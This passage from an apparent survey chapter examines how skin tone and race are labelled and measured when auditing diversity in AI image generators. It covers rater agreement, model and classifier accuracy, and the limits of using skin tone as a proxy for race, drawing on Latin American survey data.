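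Howard and colleagues also simulated how noisy readings can distort an analysis. They generated face-recognition scores that depended on a person's skin lightness, age and gender, but not on race, and fitted statistical models to explain the scores. Race was wrongly included in 16.5% of the models that used instrument readings and 99.6% of those that used readings from the full set of photographs. Only 29.2% of the models using photograph readings included lightness. Race was correlated with lightness in this sample, so it was a better proxy for true lightness than the noisy readings were. An auditor with poor skin-tone labels could mistake an effect of skin tone for an effect of race in the same way.

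### How far people agree

Human raters can allow for some differences in lighting. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google worked with Ellis Monk to create a reference set, Monk Skin Tone Examples (MST-E). It contains 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people, who span the whole Monk scale. The pictures of each person vary in lighting, pose and expression but come from one four-hour period, too short for a tan to develop or fade. Monk assigned each person one tone, using the picture that best represented their skin.

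Trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled the set, with five raters per country for each picture. Their median rating was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. On average it was 0.78 tones away, in both good and poor light. Matching pixels to the nearest Monk colour gave inaccurate labels for the same people, even when the researchers selected a patch of skin by hand.

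One reason may be that the Monk colours are not literal samples of skin. Cook and colleagues built another ten-step scale from 2,517 instrument readings of faces, with lightness values from 20 to 70. Monk's five lightest flat colours all have values above 77. An instrument and a photograph may not give the same lightness, but the gap suggests that raters learn what each step means from examples rather than simply matching colours.

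Schumann and colleagues also report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than disagreement between raters. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the five countries, and from 0.875 to 0.91 on 86,809 faces in ordinary web photographs.

These high values depend partly on the wide range of skin tones in the pictures. The tones of the 19 people in MST-E have a standard deviation of about 2.8. With that spread, a correlation of 0.9 means that one rater's labels scatter by about 0.9 tones. Suppose equally careful raters labelled portraits from a generator whose people had a standard deviation of only one tone:

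intraclass correlation = 1² / (1² + 0.94²) ≈ 0.53

Disagreement between raters would then make up almost half of the variation. An individual rater's labels are therefore least informative about how the people in the images differ when the generator produces a narrow range of skin tones.

Ratings also differed systematically between countries. In a smaller test, five professional photographers in India tended to place one person, whom Monk labeled 6, at tones 3 to 5, while five in the United States tended to choose tones 5 to 7. Only three of the 36 comparisons between the two panels were statistically significant, and chance alone could produce about two, so the larger study is much better evidence of a regional difference.

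Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for each difficult picture, two from each of five regions. At that rate, labelling the 14,000 profession images from Google's Imagen 3 evaluation would take 140,000 ratings. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on ratings for their study, which helps explain why auditors use software.

### Scale order and visible faces

The design of a rating task can change its results. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to rate skin tone by marking a range on a continuous scale, with a wider range meaning more uncertainty. They varied whether the anchors came from the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, whether the scale ran from light to dark or the reverse, and whether the picture was a portrait or a medical photograph of a skin condition.

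The choice of scale had no detectable effect on agreement, but people agreed more when they could see a face. They generally chose narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light, perhaps partly because the rating tool made them set the lower end of the range first. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect of a rater's own skin tone, but 78% of their participants were White, so the study could easily have missed one.

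Raters can agree on a face's skin tone and still be wrong, because the face also gives them clues about race, which may bias their ratings in the same way. Cook and colleagues measured the skin of eight Black and White volunteers and asked more than 1,500 people to rate portraits of the volunteers taken with three cameras. The raters corrected for some of the colour differences between pictures, but their ratings also had biases related to race. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a face's perceived race changed how light it looked, even in greyscale.

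Papers often give too little information about their labels for readers to check for these problems. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed the uncertainty and reported the resulting distribution. Four used racial terms as skin-tone categories, including "Asian-skin".

### Vision-language models compared with people

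*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) compared three small vision-language models with 60 volunteers, using Monk's labels for the MST-E pictures as the right answers. Each model received a picture of the scale along with each photograph. The three bands in the table are tones 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10.

| Rater | Average error in tones | Correct band | Exact tone |
|---|---|---|---|
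| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 19% |
| Best volunteer | 1.20 | 72% | 37% |
| Average volunteer | 1.46 | 59% | 26% |

GPT-5 mini had a smaller average error than any of the volunteers, although the best volunteer chose the exact tone slightly more often. This doesn't show that the model is better than a trained panel, because the volunteers were people who had followed a QR code on a poster at a university in Munich. The median of Schumann and colleagues' trained raters was 0.78 tones from Monk's labels. The test also covers only 19 people, whose pictures and labels had been public since 2023, so the models could have been trained on them.

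Lu's test is closer to an audit, because generated images make up three-quarters of its 7,299 pictures. Six people tried to label skin tone on finer scales, including Monk's, but reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30% of the pictures. Lu therefore used six broader categories, from pale to dark, and kept only pictures on which at least four of the six raters agreed.

Five open vision-language models chose the right skin-tone category for 40% to 49% of the pictures. Software that computed the Individual Typology Angle (ITA) from skin pixels was right for 25%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. A classifier that Lu trained on part of the collection reached 74% on the rest, and only 2% of its labels were more than one category off. Its accuracy fell to 31% on a separate set of medical photographs, though the two sets define their categories differently. Lu's accuracy figures exclude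 pictures on which people disagree, which an audit would also have to classify. Newer vision-language models may do better than the five in this test.

The types of error matter as much as their number. The vision-language models often labelled brown skin dark and tended to place intermediate tones in lighter categories, which would make a generator's output look more concentrated at the light and dark ends than it is. Matching pixels to the nearest Monk colour shifts faces towards tones 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale. Two auditors using different methods on the same images could therefore disagree about whether the generator produces too few faces in the middle of the scale or at the ends.

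### Facial features as clues to skin tone

Jin and colleagues at TikTok tried to correct for lighting by using facial features as well as colour in their INFELM classifier. They generated 2,000 training faces for each of six groups: European, Asian, Pacific Islander, African, South Asian and Native American. The faces varied in age, gender, body shape and lighting. A neural network learned to tell the six groups apart, and the final classifier combined the network's internal features with the 15 main colours of the skin. Its training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

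total error = α × (error in group) + (1 − α) × (error in skin tone)

INFELM's skin-tone ratings of 2,337 generated portraits typically differed from the human labels by about 0.94 tones, compared with about 3.2 for pixel matching and 2.1 for a general vision-language model. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight. Part of INFELM's advantage comes from its training on 9,345 other pictures from the same collection.

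This method lets racial appearance influence the skin-tone label, although auditors adopted skin-tone measures partly to avoid classifying people by race. Jin and colleagues say they used racial categories only to ensure a diverse set of training faces, but the network also learned to distinguish those categories, and the classifier uses what it learned. Two faces with identical skin pixels can therefore receive different tones because one looks African and the other European. If a generator drew Black people with unusually light skin, INFELM might label their skin darker than it is and hide the problem. Jin and colleagues do not report how the classifier performs without the facial features, so it is unclear how much those features contribute.

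Another problem is that the classifier's training faces came from Realistic Vision 5.1, one of the nine generators that Jin and colleagues audited. The classifier therefore learned how that generator depicts each group, and was then used to help compare that generator with the other eight.

INFELM chose a tone within one step of the human label about 90% of the time. But the audit sorts people into five bands of two tones each, so an error of one step puts a person in the wrong band about half the time. The published error figures are consistent with about half the labels being one step off. If that many were, roughly a third of the people would be in the wrong band.

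### Lighter skin for high-income prompts

Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, the most accurate of their three models, to audit about 2,500 generated portraits. The prompts asked for an ID photograph of a person in one of 210 occupations "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A stricter version of each prompt also ruled out make-up and required a neutral expression and a plain background. The table shows the average Monk tones, where higher numbers mean darker skin.

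| Generator | High income | Low income | Gap | Gap with stricter prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

All three generators produced people with lighter skin for high-income prompts. Across the generators, 96% of the people in the high-income portraits had tones 1 to 5, compared with 69% in the low-income portraits. Both groups had the same occupations, so occupation cannot explain the gap.

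The labelling could explain part of it. Even the stricter prompts did not specify the lighting, and generators may light poor people more dimly. GPT-5 mini could also have chosen a darker tone because a person's clothes suggested poverty. That would be the same stereotype the audit is meant to detect in the generators. Maurya and colleagues tested the model only on real photographs and acknowledge that it may behave differently on generated images.

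However, labelling errors could explain the whole gap for Gemini or GPT-5 only if they shifted one income group about 1.5 tones further than the other. That is more than GPT-5 mini's average error on real photographs, and some of those errors are in opposite directions and would cancel out. A real difference in the pictures is much more likely. The evidence is weaker for Grok, whose gap with stricter prompts is less than half as large.

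### Differences in hue

Even a perfect light-to-dark label would miss differences in hue, which Thong and colleagues measure with the hue angle. It combines b*, the yellowness value in the ITA formula, with a*, which runs from green to red:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*), in degrees

A lower angle means redder skin and a higher angle means yellower skin. Take two faces with the same lightness of 65 and the same b* of 18:

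- The first face has an a* of 16, so its hue angle is arctan(18 / 16) ≈ 48 degrees.
- The second face has an a* of 9, so its hue angle is arctan(18 / 9) ≈ 63 degrees.

Thong and colleagues divide red from yellow at a hue angle of 55 degrees, so the faces fall on opposite sides. They have the same ITA, about 40 degrees, because the ITA formula leaves out a*. A score based on lightness or ITA would count them as the same skin colour.

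Thong and colleagues measured the lightness and hue of skin in FFHQ, a widely used collection of 70,000 face photographs. By their thresholds, 53% of the faces had light skin with a red hue, and only 5% had dark skin with a yellow hue. Two generators trained on FFHQ produced almost the same mix, with a yellow hue in 17% to 18% of the generated faces, compared with 18% of the photographs. A developer who balanced light and dark skin could therefore still leave yellower skin underrepresented.

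Measuring hue does not correct for lighting, because a warm lamp or an orange tint can shift a face from red to yellow without any change in the person's skin. Using separate names for hue and lightness helps to avoid confusion. Jin and colleagues call their band for Monk tones 3 and 4 "Yellow", although the Monk scale runs from light to dark and the word has a long history as a racial label.

### Differences larger than the measurement error

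Random labelling errors matter little in a large audit. If individual labels vary randomly by about 1.2 tones, the average over 400 independent portraits varies by only 0.06 tones. Systematic errors are more serious because adding portraits does not reduce them. As with gender labels, these errors largely cancel in a comparison between two sets of pictures with similar lighting and style, but they may not cancel when the sets come from different generators.

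This makes the income gaps for Gemini and GPT-5 more trustworthy than a ranking of the two generators. Averaged over both income levels, people generated by GPT-5 Image mini were about 0.7 tones darker than those generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In Balestri's colour matching, people from the same Google model were instead about one tone darker than those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The studies used different prompts and different OpenAI models, so both results could be correct. But a difference in lighting or labelling method could also produce either gap, since both are small.

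The same caution applies to several audits of released generators. DALL-Eval's nearly identical averages do not distinguish the three generators it tests. INFELM gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 bias scores of 0.497 and 0.507, and relabelling fewer than 1% of the people could close that gap. In Imagen's profession images, the share of people in the lightest band fell from 71% to 59%. That difference is larger, but a slight change in the generator's usual lighting could move many people from tone 3 to tone 4.

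OpenAI's result for portraits of individuals is more convincing. The light-skinned share and the White share both fell by more than 20 percentage points between DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation. Race labels draw on facial features as well as colour, so a change in lighting alone probably would not have lowered both shares by that much. The result is evidence of a real change in the pictures, though not of its exact size.

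To measure smaller differences between generators, an auditor needs human labels for a sample of pictures from each one. With ten trained raters per picture, 100 pictures from a generator would be enough to estimate the classifier's average error on that generator's pictures to within about a quarter of a tone. The auditor could then subtract this error from each generator's average skin tone before comparing the averages.

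## Whether skin tone can stand in for race

Even flawless skin-tone labels would reveal the racial mix of a generator's people only if skin tone tracked race closely.

### The case for the substitution

The best reason to measure skin tone is that a picture shows it, whereas much of what people mean by race is not visible. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) separates several dimensions of race that social scientists measure in different ways, including the race people identify with, the race they select on a form, the race they think others see in them, the race others do see, and phenotype (visible traits such as skin colour and hair texture). Only phenotype and the race viewers see apply to a generated figure, because it cannot identify with a race, fill in a form or hold beliefs about how others see it. Skin tone is an easy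 part of phenotype for software to compute.

Skin tone also matters in its own right because of colorism. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) cites evidence that American schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones. An auditor who counted only racial labels would not notice if a generator drew all its Black professionals with light skin.

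A tone scale also avoids presenting racial categories as facts of nature. Hanna and colleagues welcome the shift towards visible traits that followed Buolamwini and Gebru's work, but only if researchers keep those traits distinct from race.

In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) rejected skin tone as a substitute for race and labelled their photographs by race. They gave three reasons: lighting affects how skin tone appears, skin tone varies widely within racial groups, and a single scale from light to dark cannot represent the many dimensions of race. When they computed the individual typology angle (ITA) of the faces, it did not help distinguish East Asian people from White people.

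### From a claim about tone to a claim about race

Accurate skin-tone labels are enough to show that the people in a set of images have many skin tones, but showing that they are racially diverse also requires evidence about how skin tone relates to race.

Researchers who report a count of Fitzpatrick types as "ethnic bias" make a claim about ethnicity with evidence only about skin tone. Readers can make the same mistake when describing someone else's work. In a survey of datasets, Kärkkäinen and Joo list Buolamwini and Gebru's skin types as "a proxy to race", which is not how Buolamwini and Gebru meant them. Cho and colleagues avoided this mistake in DALL-Eval by wording their conclusion as one about skin tone.

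### Two sets of a hundred people

Measurements of real people's skin show that skin tone can vary widely within a group of similar ancestry and overlap between groups of different ancestry. In *The Light Skin Allele of SLC24A5 in South Asians and Europeans*, Basu Mallick, Iliescu and colleagues (2013) measured the skin of 1,228 people from three closely related farming castes in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Their scores on the melanin index, which are higher for darker skin, ranged from 30 to 64. Earlier studies cited in the paper found ranges of 20 to 39 among 469 Europeans and 28 to 36 among nine East Asian people in the United States.

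Suppose one generator draws 50 European and 50 East Asian people, all with an index between 28 and 36, and another draws 100 people from the three castes. About a tenth of the caste members had an index below 38 and about a tenth had one above 50, so 38 and 50 can divide the index into three bands. The table gives the Shannon entropy for tone over these bands and for race over FairFace's seven categories, assuming that every label is correct.

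| Set of 100 people | Below 38 | 38 to 50 | Above 50 | Tone entropy | Race entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 European, 50 East Asian | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| South Indian, typical mix | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.58 | 0 |
| South Indian, even mix | 33 | 34 | 33 | 1 | 0 |

The European and East Asian set has no tone diversity, although most viewers would see two racial groups. A race classifier would put everyone in the South Indian sets in one category, yet those sets have moderate or perfect tone scores. The scores describe tone correctly and are misleading only if they are read as descriptions of race.

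Nine people are too few to establish the usual range for East Asia, but the example only requires that some East Asian and European people have equally light skin. The overlap also extends to darker skin. An index of 45 falls within the ranges that Basu Mallick and colleagues list for African Americans, Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and the three castes.

Genetics helps explain both kinds of overlap. A variant of the gene SLC24A5 that lightens skin is nearly universal in Europe but rare in East Asia, which suggests that light skin evolved separately in the two regions. In southern India, the variant makes up about half the copies of the gene and accounts for about 27% of the variation in pigment among the caste members. *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation* (Bose, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings from around the world and concludes that different genetic changes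 have produced similar skin colours in different populations. People can therefore have the same skin tone without sharing recent ancestry, and those who do share it can still differ in tone.

Skin tone and race are still correlated. African Americans in the same comparison had an average index of 53.4, against 29 for Europeans, and OpenAI's paired labels for its image generators showed the same pattern. But the relationship varies too much between generators for an auditor to convert tones into approximate racial shares. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, the average skin lightness (L*) of people whom a classifier labelled Black was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

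In that study, most people with a lightness below 40 were labelled "Black", but a cut-off of 40 would miss more than three quarters of the people with that label in Imagen 4 Fast's images. Imagen produced 172 people labelled Black and only 40 people of any race below the cut-off. Lighting may explain some of the difference between generators, but an auditor with only tone labels would undercount Black figures whatever the cause.

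### Prompts that name an ethnicity

Image generators can also link skin tone to race more closely than the two are linked in real life. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) used a list of 93 stigmatised identities from psychology, ranging from psoriasis to living in a trailer park. Seven were ethnic or racial: Asian American, Black or African American, Latina or Latino, Middle Eastern, multiracial, Native American and South Asian. The researchers generated 50 images for each identity with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and more for "a person" with no stigma named. Every prompt asked for a front-facing photo in daylight with a neutral background.

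To measure variety, they averaged the skin colours for each prompt and calculated how far each image's skin colour was from that average. They measured this distance in ΔE, a unit designed to match the differences people perceive. They cite a study in which skin colours less than 5 units apart looked very similar or identical.

| Average colour difference (ΔE) | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|
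| Seven ethnicity prompts | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| All 93 stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| "A person", no stigma | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

In SD XL's images, people of the same named ethnicity differed so little in skin colour that many viewers would hardly notice. The abstract's claim that ethnic identities were more uniform than others is true of SD 1.5 but not of SD XL. SD XL produced little variation for prompts in general, and slightly more for the ethnicity prompts than for "a person".

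Between SD 2.1 and SD XL, the average skin lightness in images of Black people fell from 45.9 to 32.7, while the average for the prompt "a person" stayed at about 58. The gap between the two prompts therefore widened from about 12 points to about 26.

A wider gap between prompts can raise a pooled diversity score even as each prompt becomes more uniform. If an auditor pools equal numbers of images from two prompts with the same internal spread (standard deviation), the spread of the pool is:

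pooled spread = √(spread within each prompt² + (gap between averages / 2)²)

Suppose the spread in lightness within each prompt fell from 8 points in SD 2.1 to 5 in SD XL. Given the measured gaps in average lightness between prompts, the spread across all prompts pooled together would rise from about 10 to about 14. The newer model would look more diverse because it drew Black people as uniformly very dark. Scoring each prompt separately would reveal this stereotype. Wilson and colleagues did not pool their prompts this way, but auditors who mix ethnic terms into a prompt list do.

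Wilson and colleagues reject skin tone as a proxy for race, yet they sometimes draw racial conclusions from it. They write that SD XL associates "people of color" with stigmatised identities. Their main evidence is that people with those identities had darker skin in SD XL's images than in those from earlier models. But skin was also darker in SD XL's images of "a person". In all three models, the average lightness for stigmatised identities was within 1.4 points of the average for "a person", and in SD 2.1 the stigmatised people had lighter skin on average. The figures do support a growing difference for the seven ethnicity prompts, which state the ethnicity, so nobody has to infer it from skin tone.

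They also report that SD 2.1 and SD XL gave multiracial people dark skin, which they define as a lightness of 60 or less. They interpret this as hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. But by the same definition, the average "person" in both models also had dark skin, so the cut-off alone is not evidence that the models treated multiracial people differently.

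### Race as a ranked status

Better measurements of skin would not settle these questions if race is not a property of skin. Benthall and Haynes argue that race is a system of ranked statuses that a society assigns to people, partly by appearance but also by ancestry and class. They describe two rulings on American citizenship, which the law then reserved mainly for "free white persons". In 1922, the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later, it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white. The Court changed its criterion but still excluded both men, which makes more sense if it was defending a status than if it was classifying bodies.

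If race is a ranking, counting racial labels misses much of what makes representation unequal. A set of images showing 50 White executives and 50 Black cleaners has the same race entropy as one in which 25 people of each race hold each job. Entropy also stays the same if every White figure becomes Black and every Black figure White. Hanna and colleagues similarly criticize fairness formulas in general for treating racial groups as interchangeable and so ignoring their different positions in society.

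Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores racial categories will reproduce existing inequality, but that using the categories helps to entrench them. They propose using an algorithm to look for groups that are segregated in housing or social networks, based on data about appearance, class and ancestry, and making fairness corrections for those groups instead.

Hanna and colleagues reply that race has real effects, so replacing it with race-like groups sidesteps the problem. They also expect people to interpret such groups as races. Customers of genetic testing companies already do this with their ancestry results, despite warnings from genomics researchers. Readers are likely to interpret skin-tone scores as race scores too, and a disclaimer in the methods section may do little to stop them. Benthall and Haynes's proposal would not help an auditor of generated images in any case,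 since generated people have no neighbourhoods or friends from which to detect segregation.

Hanna and colleagues advise choosing the dimension of race that fits the question, and collecting more than one where possible. For example, a study of how pictures affect viewers' racial stereotypes needs data on the race viewers perceive, while a study of colorism needs data on skin tone, preferably reported separately for each racial label to show differences within groups.

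### Classifiers that label race

A race classifier could distinguish the European and East Asian figures in the example. For their classifier's training data, Kärkkäinen and Joo started from US census categories. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few photographs, and split other categories into groups they considered visibly distinct. Their final list was White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The census usually treats Latino as an ethnicity, but they counted it as a race that "can be judged from the facial appearance".

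Three online workers labelled each face, and a label counted as correct if two of them agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded it if those workers also disagreed. The final collection of 108,501 photographs therefore leaves out some of the faces that are hardest to classify.

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the resulting classifier on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. It gave the same label as human workers for 92.8% of White people and 81.5% of Black people, but for only 61.1% of Indian, 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino people. The classifier was not equally accurate for all groups, even though its training data had similar numbers of faces from each. OpenAI's audit found no Southeast Asian people, but with error rates like these, it could have missed some.

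*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) still tests newer models against the labels of FairFace, a classifier from 2019. A high score there means that a model's answers match Kärkkäinen and Joo's scheme, not an independent fact about race.

Schemes that use the same names for racial categories can classify faces differently. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) compared FairFace with three other collections of face images, merging categories so that all four used Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained the same kind of neural network on each collection, expecting each network to learn its collection's unwritten rules for assigning race. The network trained on the BFW collection matched 90.3% of BFW's own labels but an average of only 72.2% of the other collections' labels. The gap was smaller for FairFace's network, which matched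 85.7% of its own collection's labels and an average of 81.0% of the others'.

The networks might disagree because the collections follow different rules or because they contain different faces. To find out, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a network on each part. Networks from the same collection agreed with one another more than networks from different collections did, although each was trained on only a third as many faces. This held for three of the four collections and supports the view that the rules differ. But the average gain in agreement was small, at 3% to 9%, and much of the disagreement therefore also occurs between networks trained on the same collection.

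The networks' agreement depended heavily on the ethnic group of the people pictured. Khan and Fu gathered photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
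| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gaps are wide. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections encode stereotypes of each race and are inconsistent about people who do not fit those stereotypes. They suggest, for example, that the "Black" category may be based mainly on Americans of West and Central African descent, which would explain the trouble with Ethiopian faces.

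This is a serious problem for a diversity score, because a generator that drew only stereotypical members of each race would get clear labels and could get a perfect race score. One that also drew Ethiopian, Sardinian and Filipino people would get less predictable labels. Skin tone can help measure the variety within groups, which race classifiers handle badly, but it misses many differences between groups. Reporting both measures for the same pictures, as OpenAI did, covers more than either alone.

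### Occupation, place and surname

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* uses proxies differently, by naming an occupation, an American place or a surname in each prompt (for example, "a person from Baltimore"). The auditor then compares the generated people with US census figures for that occupation, place or surname. The researchers chose 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models.

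The researchers borrowed the proxies from American anti-discrimination law. When there is no direct evidence of intent, courts and agencies have considered how employers treat people with "ethnic" names and how lenders treat certain neighbourhoods. The researchers argue that a school district could use the audit to compare products without demanding a fixed racial mix, which matters because the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional".

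The score for a prompt is the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = (sum of |generated share − census share| over all categories) / 2

If a town is 60% Black, 30% White and 10% Asian, and a generator draws its people as 20% Black, 70% White and 10% Asian, the total variation distance (TVD) is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. This means 40% of the images would need a different label to match the census. With 100 images, a generator that draws each group with the correct probability would still score about 0.06 by chance for a typical mix.

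| Generator | Average TVD | Skin tones |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | Between the other two in lightness |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | Lightest and most uniform |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | Darkest and most varied |

Stable Diffusion produced the most varied skin tones, but its racial mix was the furthest from the US census. The generator with the least varied tones nearly tied for the closest match. An auditor who used tone variety to judge whether racial representation was realistic would have ranked Stable Diffusion first instead of last. Part of the gap arose because Stable Diffusion drew more Asian people, including as chief executives, than the census figures would predict. The researchers point out that this is closer to the world's population, so a global benchmark could change the ranking.

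The method still depends on a race classifier, because the proxies determine only the prompts and the benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each figure White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Other. Two members of the research team labelled 300 images, and their kappa was 0.786 with each other and averaged 0.715 with Gemini. For the Hispanic label, agreement among the three was only 0.463, and Gemini tended to choose Hispanic for people whom the researchers saw as White. FairFace is also weak with Latino faces, so the problem is not limited to older software. Hispanic people are connected by language and place rather than by a common appearance.

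Each benchmark also rests on assumptions about what a generator should draw. Occupational figures reflect past exclusion. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and the researchers leave it to institutions to decide whether pictures of lawyers should match that figure. Surnames are a good guide only when most people with the same surname share a background. All three generators had a TVD below 0.1 for Schmidt, Chen and Kim, but a generator could score that low by drawing the same stereotype every time. If 95% of the people with a surname were Asian, drawing only Asian people would give a TVD of 0.05.

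The comparison with the census also mixes two of the dimensions that Hanna and colleagues separate. The census records the race people choose for themselves, while Gemini labels how a figure looks. Suppose half of a town's residents call themselves Hispanic, and a classifier labels three in ten of those residents White. Photographs of the town's residents would then have a TVD of 0.15 from its census entry, even if every other label matched the census. An auditor would have to run the classifier on photographs of people whose census answers are known to find out how much of a generator's score comes from this mismatch.

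## How the measures fare across cultures

Anyone who uses a diversity score assumes that its categories mean the same thing in every setting and to every viewer. This assumption seems safest for skin tone, because a printed shade is the same everywhere. Sociologists in Latin America have tested the assumption for skin tone on a large scale since 2010, using one colour chart in face-to-face surveys.

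### One palette in eight countries

The Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America (PERLA), based at Princeton University, took eleven skin tones from photographs on the internet and numbered them from 1 (lightest) to 11 (darkest). A single company printed every copy of the palette. Interviewers matched each person's face to a tone on the palette and were told to ignore everything else about the person. Balestri's audit of image generators uses the same palette with the numbers reversed.

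Telles, Flores and Urrea (2014), in *Pigmentocracies*, covered eight countries by combining PERLA's surveys with the AmericasBarometer, an opinion survey that used the same palette. They compared people aged 25 and over who had the same sex, age, region, size of town and parental occupation, and found that those with darker skin had spent fewer years in school in all eight countries.

| Country | Average tone | Standard deviation | Years of schooling lost per standard deviation | Years lost per palette step |
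|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 5.0 | 1.47 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Guatemala | 5.0 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Peru | 4.6 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 2.16 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Mexico | 4.5 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The last column is the fourth divided by the third. The table leaves out Colombia, the Dominican Republic and Ecuador because *Pigmentocracies* gives two different estimates for each, all negative.

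Telles and colleagues measured skin tone relative to each country's average and spread, since the mix of tones differs between countries. Brazil's penalty is larger than Mexico's per standard deviation but smaller per palette step, because Brazilians' tones are more spread out. The gap between the two countries is well within sampling error, but the reversal shows that researchers using a shared palette must still choose whether to compare people with their compatriots or with a fixed scale.

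Schooling varied much less regularly with self-declared race than with skin tone. Brazilians who called themselves *pardo* (brown or mixed) had 0.44 fewer years of schooling than those who called themselves White, and those who called themselves *preto* (black) had 0.94 fewer. When Telles and colleagues controlled for skin tone, neither gap was distinguishable from zero, but the effect of tone remained. In the Dominican Republic, people who called themselves *mulato* had about 1.6 more years of schooling than those who called themselves White. Telles and colleagues suspect that educated Dominicans are more likely to use the term.

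Later studies found similar patterns. *Unveiling the Cosmic Race* (2022) finds lower household income per person among people with darker skin across 25 countries. Castillo and Salgado (2026), in *Beyond pigmentocracy*, analysed 23,163 people in 18 countries and estimated that people whose skin is one standard deviation darker have 0.3 to 0.5 fewer years of schooling. They interpret this difference as a causal effect, which requires that their controls capture everything else that influences both skin tone and schooling.

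An interviewer's skin-tone rating is one person's impression. Castillo and Salgado point out that AmericasBarometer interviewers record skin tone after the interview, when they have heard the person speak and perhaps seen their home. If interviewers rate poorer people as darker, their ratings create part of the link between skin tone and schooling. Adjusting for each interviewer's habits made the estimated schooling penalty for darker skin larger, so interviewers who consistently rate people too dark or too light do not explain it. But the adjustment cannot remove a bias that all interviewers share.

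These surveys are the best evidence that skin tone is worth measuring in its own right outside the United States.

### The same tone, a different race

*Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race* (2014) compares palette ratings with self-declared race in four countries, using AmericasBarometer surveys from 2010 and 2012.

| Country | Average tone (standard deviation) | Call themselves White, all adults | Call themselves White, tones 1–3 | Call themselves Black, tones 9–11 |
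|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5.14 (1.91) | 31% | about 80% | over 90% |
| Brazil | 4.58 (2.18) | 35% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Colombia | 4.26 (1.75) | 31% | about 60% | about 80% |
| Dominican Republic | 5.16 (1.92) | 11% | about 40% | just over 60% |

Panama and the Dominican Republic have almost the same average skin tone and the same spread, so a generator that reproduced either population would get a very similar skin-tone score. Yet nearly three times as many Panamanians as Dominicans call themselves White. An auditor would therefore need a different conversion for each country to turn skin tones into racial shares. The figures for the darkest tones are rough because only about 4% of people had them.

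Some of the differences between countries could come from interviewers using the palette differently. *Admixture in Latin America* avoids that problem by comparing instrument readings on the melanin index among people in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Among people who called themselves White, "Mixed" or "Native", the average skin tone within each group varied by only about 2 units between countries. Among people who called themselves Black, it varied by about 25 units, roughly the gap between the African American and European averages in Basu Mallick and colleagues' comparison. The data do not cover Panama or the Dominican Republic, so they cannot explain the contrast between those two.

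### Brazil: who is looking, and where

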